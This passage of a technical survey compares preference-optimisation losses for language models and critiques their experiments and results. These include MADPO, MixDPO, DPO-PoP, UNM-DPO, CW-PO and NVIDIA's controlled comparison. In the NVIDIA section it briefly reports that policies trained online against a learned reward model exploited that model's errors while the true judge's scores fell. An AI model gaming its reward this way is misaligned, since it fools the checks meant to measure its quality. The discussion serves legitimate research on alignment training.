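The coefficient c is above 1 for gaps smaller than a threshold τ and below 1 for larger ones. With many labels per pair, this changes the target from h to c·h, so the policy learns gaps that are too large for close pairs.

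With one label per pair and c set to 4, w is 1.39 when h is 0.4 and 1.05 when h is 3.0, but it falls to 0.42 when h is −0.4 and to about 0.0001 when h is −3.0. MADPO therefore gives almost no weight to a label that the reward model moderately contradicts, although Rho presents the method as a way to learn more from hard pairs.

The weight on strong contradictions needs a cap because large weights could destabilise training. If h is −8 and c is 0.5, for example, the formula gives a weight of 54. Rho therefore sets the weight to 1 whenever h is −τ or lower. The cap also weakens the intended restraint on easy pairs. With many labels, a pair with a true gap of 8 and a c of 0.5 should have a target of 4. The cap raises the target to 7.98, almost the full gap, because it reduces the weight of the minority labels that would hold the gap down.

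Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and compared the methods on 1,000 held-out examples. Depending on the sampling temperature, MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO. A version of MADPO without the restraint on easy pairs did about as well as the full method at most temperatures, but the full method led by 5.2 points at temperature zero.

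In a stress test, Rho reversed the labels on 30% of the training pairs, choosing pairs with large reward gaps. The gradients spiked without the cap and stayed close to plain DPO's with it. The cap kept training stable, but the test does not show that MADPO resists wrong labels, because the cap gives the reversed pairs the same weight as in DPO.

### MixDPO sends near-ties to supervised training

Another option is to stop comparing the answers when the preference is weak. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first showed that these comparisons can do harm. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three samples of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and performance fell as the rating gaps became smaller. They attribute this to DPO lowering the probabilities of both answers when the two are similar.

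MixDPO sorts the pairs from the widest rating gap to the narrowest. It uses DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then trains the model to reproduce the chosen answer in the remaining 7,387. This supervised loss is the average of −log π over the chosen answer's tokens. It raises the chosen answer's probability directly and ignores the rejected answer.

This is a sensible use of the close pair because both answers are good and imitating either does little harm, but it would be less sensible for two bad answers with similar ratings.

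| Method, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| SimPO | 6.8 | 14.0 | 20.2 |
| SelectiveDPO, which discards hard pairs | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |

MixDPO clearly leads on AlpacaEval 2 but has the lowest Arena-Hard score of the four. Pang and colleagues also ran a version that discarded the hard pairs after the same DPO stage. Using those pairs for supervised training instead gave a notably higher length-corrected score, which is direct evidence against discarding them.

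The results depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the length-corrected score from 14.4 to 6.5, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the score to 3.8. To imitate rating errors, Pang and colleagues also swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth. The score fell to 8.7, slightly below DPO's, so the benefit depends on identifying the right pairs.

### A misranked pair with a wrong or right label

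Suppose the recorded gap on the clear pair is −3.0. As with KLDPO and Dr. DPO, a small push is better if the label is wrong, and a large push is better if the label is right.

The table uses the example batch. For β-DPO, it assumes that h₀ is two standard deviations above the pair's gap and that β is unchanged, and it multiplies the push by the pair's relative chance of selection. For MADPO, it assumes an accurate reward model and c = 4.

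| Method | Push if the label is wrong | Push if the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| γ-PO | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AMaPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| β-DPO | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MADPO | 0.0001 | 1.00 |

β-DPO's filter helps when the label is wrong and slows learning when it is right. MADPO helps in both cases, but only because the example gives it a reward model that knows the answer. γ-PO offers almost no protection against a badly misranked wrong label, since its margin can't be negative.

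AMaPO and γ-PO differ more once the gap has risen above zero. At a gap of 0.4, AMaPO still pushes with a strength of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for γ-PO. This stronger push brings the clear pair to its true gap sooner if the label is right, but moves the policy further in the wrong direction if it is not. On the close pair, 0.4 is already the correct gap, so AMaPO's strong push makes the policy overshoot even when the label is correct.

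MixDPO treats each pair according to the gap between its two ratings. If a faulty rating puts the worse answer far ahead, MixDPO applies DPO to the pair at full strength, which trains the model to prefer the worse answer. If the ratings are nearly equal, the model learns to imitate whichever answer is rated higher.

### The policy's gap is weak evidence about the label

Using the policy's own gap to judge a label is circular, because training on that label helped to produce the gap. In the DPO version of γ-PO, every gap starts at zero and all the margins start equal. Pairs that the policy learns quickly then develop wider gaps and get larger margins, which widen the gaps further. Wrong labels can also be easy to learn. If many of them favour longer answers, for example, the policy can learn that pattern, and γ-PO will treat those labels as reliable.

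The circularity has the opposite effect in AMaPO. When a wrong label contradicts many similar pairs, the policy's gap on the mislabeled pair stays low, so AMaPO keeps training on it at nearly full strength. A low gap, like FA-DPO's features, can't be used to tell a wrong label from a near-tie or from a correct label on a pair that is hard for the policy to learn.

The methods built on the policy's gap only partly guard against the problem. γ-PO keeps its margins close together, which limits the problem but also limits what the method can do. Its tests with flipped labels report final scores, not whether the flipped pairs had smaller margins than the others. β-DPO averages the gaps over a batch, which reduces noise but not a bias that the pairs share. α-DPO measures change from the reference policy, but training produces that change.

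AMaPO computes its margin from the policy, but its update treats the margin as a constant, so training can't lower the loss by shrinking the margin. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that noisy preference data could affect their estimate of the suitable gap, and they did not test AMaPO with flipped labels.

The evidence that MADPO and MixDPO use comes from the training data rather than from the policy. Rho proves that small errors in the reward model cause only small changes in MADPO's loss. However, the theorem assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model is trained on the same labels it is later used to assess. In MixDPO, the same ratings determine both the label and the gap, so a large rating error produces a wrong label that looks like a clear preference.

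A developer could reduce the circularity by splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a reward model trained on the others. That model can't have memorised isolated wrong labels in the part it scores, though it can still learn a bias that runs through the whole data set.

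## Learning preference strength and noise from annotations

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the policy's own gaps can, for example, ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger, or have several people grade the same pair. If each pair has only one label, the developer has to look for patterns across many prompts or many people.

### DPO-PoP compares two preferences

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), the annotator sees two preferences at once and says which is stronger. Shown the clear pair and the close pair, the annotator would pick the clear pair without having to give either a number. The idea comes from MACBETH, a decision-analysis method that builds a numerical scale from people's comparisons of differences.

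Their method, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), uses the policy's current gap on the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

L = −log σ(u_s − clip(u_w)),

where u_s and u_w are the implicit reward gaps of the stronger and weaker preferences. Clipping keeps the margin between 0 and 10. The update treats the margin as a constant, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The margin also comes from a slowly updated copy of the policy, so it changes gradually.

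If the close pair's gap is 0.4, the clear pair has a margin of 0.4 and gets a push of 0.60 when its own gap is zero. If the close pair's gap overshoots to 2.0, the clear pair's margin also rises to 2.0. The size of the margins therefore depends on the policy, and the annotations provide the order of the preferences. As with the other margin losses, the loss sets no finite target for the gap.

#### Iterative and random sampling

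Each comparison trains the policy only on the stronger preference, so the choice of comparisons affects how often each preference counts. Chittepu and colleagues tried two schemes:

- Iterative sampling compares every preference with k weaker ones, so the policy trains on each preference equally often.
- Random sampling pairs preferences at random. A preference stronger than 90% of the others wins about 90% of its comparisons, so the policy trains on it nine times as often as on one that is stronger than only 10%.

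Random sampling therefore combines a margin with a weight, much like the scaled loss from HelpSteer2. Annotation is also easier with random sampling, because iterative sampling requires searching for k weaker preferences each time.

In the main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues derived the labels from UltraFeedback's ratings, set k to 2 and then discarded the ratings. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over six runs. Accuracy is the share of UltraFeedback test pairs that the policy ranks correctly. The win rate is against plain DPO, with a reward model as judge.

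| Method | Accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – | 11.7 |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Rating difference as margin | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Rating difference as weight | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

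Random sampling led to the best answers, although iterative sampling produced the best classifier. The iterative version ranked more weak preferences correctly but did worse on strong ones, which Chittepu and colleagues suggest harmed its answers. Random sampling's lead over the rating-margin method is within the margin of error on win rate, but clearer on AlpacaEval 2.

The judge was trained on the same data set as the policies. An independent reward model gave a similar result, with win rates of 64.3% for random sampling and 62.8% for the rating margin.

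#### Labels from GPT-4.1

Labels derived from ratings don't show whether direct comparisons would work, so Chittepu and colleagues paired 5,000 preferences at random and used GPT-4.1 to judge which preference in each pair was stronger. It labelled 7.9% of the pairs as ties and matched the rating order on 75.4% of the rest. Random DPO-PoP won 62.2% of comparisons with DPO, compared with 56.9% for the rating margin. It had no advantage on RewardBench, and its test accuracy was almost the same as DPO's. No human annotators took part, so it remains unclear whether people find such comparisons easier than ratings.

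With k at 2, DPO-PoP also takes twice as many training steps as one pass of DPO over the same preferences. On the full data set, no baseline matched random DPO-PoP's win rate even after a second pass, so extra steps don't explain its lead there. On a subset of 7,500 preferences, however, random DPO-PoP had a win rate of 57% with k at 1, where the number of steps was equal, compared with 60% for the rating margin. DPO-PoP reached 77% only with k at 4 or 8. The 17-point lead that Chittepu and colleagues report for small data sets may therefore be largely due to longer training.

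#### Two tests with noisy labels

Chittepu and colleagues then randomly reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of the strength judgments. Win rates fell for both sampling schemes, which suggests that the judgments help the policy write better answers. But the iterative version's accuracy rose slightly, even at 50%, where the labels contain no information about strength, so its high accuracy can't come from those judgments. Chittepu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the sampling scheme, but plain DPO also trains on every preference equally often and reaches only 71%, so the cause is still unclear.

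The second test kept the correct label with probability σ((m_s − m_w)/T), where m_s and m_w are the strengths of the two preferences and T is a temperature, so labels were flipped most often when the strengths were similar. As T rose from 1 to 16, the win rate went from 56% to 59% with random sampling and stayed between 54% and 56% with iterative sampling. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to annotator noise.

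That conclusion seems too strong. Ratings from 1 to 10 produce strengths that differ by at most 9, so at T = 16 a label is correct at most 64% of the time. Even at T = 1, random sampling's win rate was six points below the 62.4% in the main experiment. Moderate noise may already have removed much of the benefit, leaving little for further noise to remove.

### UNM-DPO gives each prompt a noise scale

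DPO-PoP estimates preference strength but assumes the same amount of noise on every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary. In their choice model, an annotator perceives each answer's reward plus random noise multiplied by a scale q, which depends on the prompt. With the same Gumbel noise as in ODPO, the probability of preferring the first answer is

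σ((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/q).

A larger q moves the choice probability closer to 50%. The close pair's 60% could come from a reward gap of 0.4 with q at 1, or from a gap of 3.0 with q at 7.5. Doubling the rewards and q together leaves every choice probability unchanged, so even unlimited yes-or-no labels can determine only the ratio of the gap to q.

#### Two places for the margin

UNM-DPO (uncertainty-normalised margin DPO) combines this scale with a margin m, which is 1, 2 or 3 according to the annotators' grade. The two versions differ in what they divide by q:

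- advantage-only (AO): −log σ(u/q − m)
- whole-residual (WR): −log σ((u − m)/q)

In AO, the term inside σ is positive only when the gap exceeds q·m. In WR, the threshold is m regardless of the noise, and q controls how sharply the loss changes around it. The table shows the effect for a pair with the top grade.

| Version and noise scale | Threshold | Push at gap 0 | Push at gap 3.0 | Push at gap 6.0 |
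|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, q = 1 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| AO, q = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |
| AO, q = 2 | 6.0 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| WR, q = 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| WR, q = 2 | 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

AO makes sense if "much better" means that the difference is large compared with the noise, because the same grade then implies a wider reward gap on a noisier prompt. WR makes sense if the grade describes the reward gap itself. In both versions, a noisier prompt starts with a smaller gradient but keeps a larger share of it as the reward gap widens.

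#### Five pilot policies

The scale is hard to learn alongside the policy. In an earlier experiment that tried this, most gaps were below their margins, and increasing q made every shortfall look smaller. Nearly all the scales rose to the upper limit of 2. Khorasani and colleagues therefore fit the scale first:

1. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, called pilots. Each pilot learns from four groups, using the graded margins with q fixed at 1.
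2. Each pilot calculates the implicit reward gaps on the group it did not train on.
3. A small network learns to predict q from an embedding of the prompt. It minimises the WR loss on the pilots' gaps, plus a penalty for moving q away from 1. Every q must lie between 0.5 and 2, and their geometric mean over the training prompts must be 1.
4. The network's weights then stay fixed while the final policy trains.

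A smaller q lowers the loss when a gap exceeds its margin, and a larger q lowers it when the gap falls short. For example, if a pilot's gap is 2 below its margin, raising q from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.31. The network cannot raise q everywhere because of the requirement on the mean.

Answer length can distort this fit, because implicit gaps add up over tokens. Khorasani and colleagues prove this with two prompts that have the same margins, gaps per token and average answer length. The prompt whose answer lengths vary more gets the larger q. Their length-normalised version, ULNM-DPO-WR, divides each answer's log probability ratio by its number of tokens, both when fitting q and when training the final policy. Unlike SimPO, it keeps the reference policy.

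#### When margins identify the scale

Khorasani and colleagues also ask when the WR model determines q. Suppose we know the value inside the loss, t = (gap − m)/q, for several comparisons on one prompt. One comparison isn't enough to determine q, because t = 1 and m = 1 could mean a gap of 2 with q = 1 or a gap of 3 with q = 2.

A second comparison of the same two answers with a different margin determines both q and the gap. If t is 0 when m is 3, then raising m from 1 to 3 lowered t from 1 to 0, so q is 2 and the gap is 3.

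Three answers can also be enough to find q. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a margin of 1, and the values of t are 0.5, 0 and 1. The A–B and B–C reward gaps add up to the A–C gap, so adding the first two values of t and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q. This equals −0.5, so q is again 2. If the A–C margin were 2 instead, the margins would cancel too, and q would remain unknown.

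The theorem generalises these examples. The values of t determine q and all the compared gaps if and only if we cannot assign one number to each answer so that the differences between the numbers equal the margins. To see why, multiply q by some a other than 1. To keep t unchanged, each gap must become

a·gap + (1 − a)·m.

The new gaps are consistent with one reward per answer only if the margins are too. If the margins are consistent, q can take any positive value.

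The theorem offers little support for the method in practice. It assumes the values of t are known, but annotators supply only a choice and a grade. Excluding comparisons of an answer with itself, none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 meets the condition. In HelpSteer3, a larger NVIDIA data set of graded preferences, 12 of 22,756 prompts do. The fitted scale therefore depends on sharing information between prompts, as Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge.

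#### Results and the effect of length normalisation

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, with 150 updates for each final policy. They used a reward model to compare the answers with those of a matched DPO policy on two sets of prompts. They also ran AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge and GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline, so those scores aren't comparable with the usual AlpacaEval 2 figures.

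| Method | Win rate over DPO, 400 prompts | Win rate over DPO, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.00 | 50.00 | 16.39 |
| Graded margin | 58.13 | 54.75 | 15.72 |
| UNM-DPO, AO | 54.50 | 53.31 | 15.80 |
| UNM-DPO, WR | 59.38 | 55.81 | 16.98 |
| SimPO | 61.00 | 58.94 | 15.30 |
| ULNM-DPO-WR with q fixed at 1 | 62.00 | 56.56 | 17.83 |
| ULNM-DPO-WR | 68.00 | 65.31 | 21.62 |

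ULNM-DPO-WR has the highest score in every column, and its answers were slightly shorter than DPO's. The 800-prompt result is the better test, because Khorasani and colleagues selected this version using the 400 prompts.

The run with q fixed at 1 separates the effect of learning the scale from that of length normalisation. Adding length normalisation to the graded margin raised the three scores by 3.9, 1.8 and 2.1 points. Learning the scale as well raised them by another 6.0, 8.8 and 3.8 points. The policy with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time in a direct comparison on the 800 prompts (confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%).

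Without length normalisation, adding the learned scale to the graded margin helped by only about one point in the WR version and lowered both win rates in the AO version. This suggests that length variation worsens the fit, but the WR comparison also differs in pilot size. The 8B policy without length normalisation used a scale fitted with 1B pilots, whereas ULNM-DPO-WR used 8B pilots.

The main results come from one training seed, so the confidence intervals reflect the choice of prompts but not the variation between runs. The method also takes a lot of compute. The five 8B pilots took 1,133 updates in total, more than seven times as many as the final policy.

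#### The fitted scale need not be annotator noise

Khorasani and colleagues warn that q measures how far the pilots' gaps fall from the margins. A large q could reflect disagreement among annotators, but also a difficult task, an unclear prompt or a pilot that learned badly. The fit can also create differences in q that aren't in the data. If the pilots' gaps for two prompts both exceed their margins by 0.55, the loss is lower when the two q values differ than when they are equal.

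An earlier experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct tested a scale based on annotator disagreement. HelpSteer3 includes each annotator's grades, so Khorasani and colleagues trained a network to predict from the prompt how widely the grades would vary. Its predictions correlated at only 0.015 with the actual spread on held-out prompts. Yet a WR policy using this scale won 56.0% and 54.4% of comparisons with DPO on the two sets of prompts, while a policy using the graded margin alone won about 50.5%. A scale can therefore appear to improve a policy even when it contains almost no information about annotator disagreement.

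### MixDPO lets sensitivity vary between people

UNM-DPO assigns noise to prompts, but people also differ in how consistently they choose the better answer. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models this variation with a distribution of sensitivities. A later, unrelated method from Pang and colleagues, also called MixDPO, uses near-ties for supervised training.

Write Δ for the implicit reward gap before multiplication by β. DPO uses one β for every label, while MixDPO treats β as a random draw and averages the choice probability:

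L = −log E[σ(βΔ)].

The developer chooses a lognormal or gamma distribution for β, and training adjusts its shape. The approach comes from mixed logit models, which economists use to study choices such as how people travel to work.

Suppose half the annotators have 0.5 times the average sensitivity and the other half have 1.5 times. At a gap of −3.0, measured at average sensitivity, DPO's push is 0.95 and MixDPO's is 0.47. A label that contradicts the policy has less influence in MixDPO because it may come from someone who barely distinguishes the two answers. At a gap of 6.0, MixDPO's push is the larger one, at 0.012 compared with 0.002 for DPO. MixDPO uses the same distribution of sensitivities for every pair, so it doesn't estimate how strong any particular preference is.

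Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on two data sets with diverse annotators, PRISM and Community Alignment, and on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, which had about 115 annotators. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Data and model | DPO | Lognormal MixDPO | Gamma MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
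| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic dialogues, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic dialogues, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The lognormal version never scores below DPO, while the gamma version has both the largest gain and the largest losses. The gains are less certain because a second set of win rates in the paper lists DPO at 58.7% for Pythia on PRISM instead of 51.1%, a difference almost as large as the lognormal version's gain. A lognormal distribution with fixed parameters scores 63.5%, above the 61.0% for the learned one, so the improvement may not come from learning the distribution. Khorasani and colleagues found lognormal MixDPO no better than DPO on HelpSteer3.

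During training, the variance of β fell quickly on the Anthropic dialogues and more slowly on the other two data sets. Imai and colleagues see this as a measure of how much people's preference strength varies. But on the Anthropic data, gamma MixDPO scored 11 and 17 points lower than DPO, although the two should behave alike if β collapsed to a single value.

A more basic problem is that choice rates alone can't reveal the distribution of sensitivities if every pair's reward gap is free to vary, because for almost any distribution, some gap will reproduce a given choice rate. MixDPO also assumes that everyone agrees which answer is better and differs only in how strongly they respond. It does not represent cases where someone who values brevity and someone who values detail prefer different answers.

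### Weighting a weak model's labels by confidence

A small model can learn from a limited set of human labels and then estimate its confidence on new pairs. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained annotator models of 125 million and 500 million parameters with the Bradley-Terry loss, usually on 30% of a data set. The small model then labelled the remaining pairs for training a larger policy.

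If the small model scores the chosen answer higher by s, its implied probability of being right is p = σ(s). Confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO) multiplies the pair's loss by

2p − 1.

The clear pair has a weight of 0.91 and the close pair 0.20. If 60 of 100 similar labels are right and 40 are wrong, their net effect at a gap of zero equals that of 20 correct labels, which is one way to justify the weight of 0.20. Furuta and colleagues' GDPO uses the same factor inside the logistic function, whereas in CW-PO it only changes the size of the gradient.

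The next table shows how often a reward model preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's, averaged over the Anthropic dialogues, Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback. The middle column gives results for unweighted labels from a small model trained by an earlier method.

| Policy and loss | Human labels | Weak labels, unweighted | Weak labels, CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
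| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| OPT-13B, robust DPO | 56.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, robust DPO | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.3 |

CW-PO has the best average in every row, although it is beaten on some individual data sets. The weighting doesn't account for all of this advantage, because CW-PO's annotator models were also better, agreeing with human labels about 65% of the time, compared with 55% for those trained by the earlier method.

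Comparisons that use the same annotator model are more informative. On Qwen2.5-7B, the weight 2p − 1 gave an average of 72.7 on the Anthropic data, while using p itself, which never falls below one half, gave 69.4. Weighting also beat keeping only the 30% most confident labels by 72.3 to 68.5 on average across OPT-1.3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

CW-PO scored 70.3% with human labels on 20% of the Anthropic pairs, compared with 69.7% for DPO with human labels on all of them. These are single runs, so the 0.6-point difference doesn't show that CW-PO is better, but matching DPO would still mean that CW-PO needs far fewer human labels. In another comparison, with 30% of the labels and OPT-1.3B, CW-PO scored 69.9%, below the 71.9% for DPO with all the human labels.

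The confidence weight combines strength and noise in one number. A small model may give a pair a probability of 0.60 because the answers are nearly equal, because people's labels for similar pairs conflict, or because the model is unreliable on the subject. A low weight is reasonable in all three cases if the aim is to limit damage from wrong labels. But the weight would be a poor basis for a target gap, because the true gap could be large in the third case.

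### What data would separate strength from noise

One comparison per prompt can't separate preference strength from noise, because a wider reward gap can offset more noise. Asking more people to make the same comparison only gives a more precise estimate of the ratio of the gap to the noise.

Grades from many people can separate preference strength from noise if each grade covers the same range of reward gaps on every prompt. Suppose people call an answer "much better" when they perceive a difference above 2. On prompts A and B, 95% of people prefer the first answer, but 73% call it much better on A and 88% do on B. The log-odds of preferring the first answer are 3 on both prompts, and the log-odds of calling it much better are 1 on A and 2 on B. In the choice model, raising the threshold from 0 to 2 lowers the log-odds by 2/q, where q is the noise scale. So q is 1 and the reward gap is 3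 on prompt A, while q is 2 and the reward gap is 6 on prompt B.

This takes far more data than developers usually collect. With 100 graded labels on prompt A, the fall of 2 in the log-odds would have a standard error of about 0.4. HelpSteer3 has only a few annotators per pair, so a developer would have to pool labels across prompts and assume that similar prompts have similar noise.

The grades in HelpSteer3 contain some information about reliability. Khorasani and colleagues held out one annotator's judgment at a time and kept the cases where the others all preferred the same answer. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their average grade was weak and 100% of the time when it was strong. But a strong grade could predict agreement because the reward gap is wide or because the prompt has little noise, and this test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

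Comparing preferences, as in DPO-PoP, could help put prompts on a common scale. An annotator who sees both prompts could say whether the gap on prompt B is wider than the gap on prompt A. This would test the assumption about grades, which fails if annotators call an answer "much better" at a smaller gap on some prompts than on others. If the threshold on prompt B were 1 instead of 2, the same percentages would mean a gap of 3 and a q of 1, as on prompt A.

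## How the objectives compare under equal conditions

Most of the results so far come from the teams that invented the methods, each using its own choice of data, starting model and judge. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA kept all three fixed and changed only the training method. Several independent teams have also compared some of these losses, with varying amounts of tuning.

### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

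The NVIDIA experiment uses a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, instead of human annotators. Its scores are used to label the training data and later to evaluate the trained policies. A loss therefore succeeds if training with it leads to answers that the same model scores highly.

Sun and colleagues first trained the 8B and 70B Llama 3 base models to imitate 100,000 answers from another NVIDIA model. All preference training started from these two checkpoints. For each of 120,000 prompts, the checkpoint generated several answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and a random one became the rejected answer.

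They tuned each loss on 1,024 separate prompts, then trained the best 8B version three times and the best 70B version once. The table gives each policy's percentage win rate against its starting checkpoint. The test prompts come from the same collection of user conversations as the training prompts, but the AlpacaEval prompts come from elsewhere. "Soft target" is the RPO loss, and "squared" is REBEL's loss with a fixed reference. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

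| Loss | 8B, test prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, test prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| Soft target | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Squared | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

At 8B, the scores of DPO, SimPO and the soft-target loss are too close to separate, with confidence intervals of ±1.1 to ±1.5 points on the test prompts. DPO was trained only on which answer scored higher. The soft-target loss did not beat DPO even under ideal conditions for gap matching, where it was trained on the exact reward gaps from the same judge that graded the policies. The squared loss used the same reward gaps and scored 7 points below DPO at 8B and nearly 10 points below at 70B. Training on four answers per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference.

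The tie between DPO and the soft-target loss may be partly due to tuning. Sun and colleagues searched values from 1 to 100 for η, which multiplies the reward gap. For a reward gap of 0.1, the soft label is 0.52 when η is 1 and 0.99995 when η is 100. At the top of that range, the soft-target loss is almost the same as DPO, so the tuned loss may have used few soft labels.

The judge's scores define the true rewards, so the experiment also has no wrong labels and no uncertainty about the rewards. It therefore tests how well the objectives use preference strength, but not how well they correct for noise or uncertainty.

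### New answers and learned rewards

Sun and colleagues also trained policies online, with each policy generating four new answers to each prompt. The true judge scored the answers in one set of runs, and a reward model trained on the preference data scored them in the other. The table gives win rates on the test prompts.

| Loss and source of rewards | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft target, true judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
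| Squared, true judge | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| Soft target, learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| Squared, learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.6 |

With the true judge, online training beat offline training for both losses. In this setting, the squared loss is equivalent to RLOO with the KL penalty included in the reward. The soft-target loss scored 7.2 points higher than the squared loss at 70B, although each figure comes from one run. Several squared-loss runs at 70B crashed partway through, while all the soft-target runs were stable, probably because the soft-target loss limits the push on each answer and the squared loss does not.

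With the learned reward model, the gains almost vanished. The learned model's scores kept rising during training while the true judge's scores fell, so the policies were exploiting the learned model's errors. DPO, trained on preference data from the same source without a reward model, won 70.5% and 81.7% of comparisons. This result is relevant to human preferences because developers never have the true judge and must learn a reward model from a limited set of comparisons. But Sun and colleagues tested learned rewards only online, so their results don't show how well an offline gap-matching loss would work with learned scores.

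Repeating the training had a larger effect than most changes of loss. In each new round, Sun and colleagues generated new answers and made the latest policy the reference. Win rates after the three rounds were 68.0, 76.1 and 83.0% for offline DPO at 8B, and 75.9, 85.2 and 90.3% for the offline soft-target loss at 70B. The later rounds also used new prompts, so the gains can't be attributed to the moving reference alone.

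### Why REBEL's results look different

In the NVIDIA experiment, the squared loss was clearly worse than DPO. Gao and colleagues found the opposite with REBEL, which beat iterative DPO by 7 to 8 points on Reddit summaries and plain DPO by 3.4 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. Five differences between the experiments could help explain the conflicting results.

REBEL's moving reference can't explain either lead. In the first Llama-3 round, REBEL and DPO trained on the same pairs with the same reference. In the summary experiment, the reference moved for both methods. But a moving reference could explain part of NVIDIA's result, because a finite target limits how far the policy moves in one round and later rounds add to that movement. Sun and colleagues did not test the squared loss over several rounds.

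In the Llama-3 experiment, Gao and colleagues paired the best of five answers with the worst, and they report that the wider reward gaps helped. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA paired the best answer with a random one, which makes the gaps more uneven. If five scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the gap is 37% of its average when the best answer is paired with the worst, and 65% when it is paired with a random one of the other four. The squared loss produces updates in proportion to the gap, so a few wide pairs have more influence in NVIDIA's data than in Gao and colleagues' data.

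For the squared loss, Sun and colleagues fixed η at 1 and searched values of β from 0.003 to 0.1, so the target change in the log-odds between two answers was at most 333 times the reward gap. In REBEL's first Llama-3 round, the multiplier was one million. The two reward models use different units, so these multipliers are not directly comparable, but a difference this large probably changes what the loss does. With a multiplier of 333, a reward gap of 0.1 gives a target of 33, which a policy can reach and overshoot. With a multiplier of one million, the policy cannot reach the target, so the squared loss mainly reweights the pairs.

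On summaries, changing the step size moved REBEL's win rate by more than its lead over iterative DPO. The choice of data also mattered more than the choice of loss. Gao and colleagues note that DPO scores only about 28% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 when trained on UltraFeedback's original answers. Their own baseline, trained on new answers from the starting model, scored 44.9%. This gain of about 17 points is five times REBEL's lead.

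Sun and colleagues graded policies with the same judge that supplied the training rewards, while Gao and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4 models. When 2.8B-parameter models wrote summaries, REBEL led iterative DPO by 7.1 points in GPT-4's judgments but by only 0.07 in average reward score. Sun and colleagues' grading method might therefore have shown little difference between the two objectives.

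The reward scale is the most plausible explanation for the Llama-3 result. If so, the two findings are compatible, because giving strong preferences more weight can help even though fitting a policy to a finite target with a squared loss can hurt. The reward scale doesn't explain REBEL's lead on summaries, where the step size was 1 and the targets were within reach. Testing REBEL with NVIDIA's judge, several rounds and a wider range of multipliers would help settle the question.

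### Independent comparisons

Four other studies compare at least one margin, robust or regression method with DPO.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses with the same search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. One of them, Cal-DPO, adds a squared penalty that pulls each answer's log probability ratio towards a constant, which is positive for chosen answers and negative for rejected ones.

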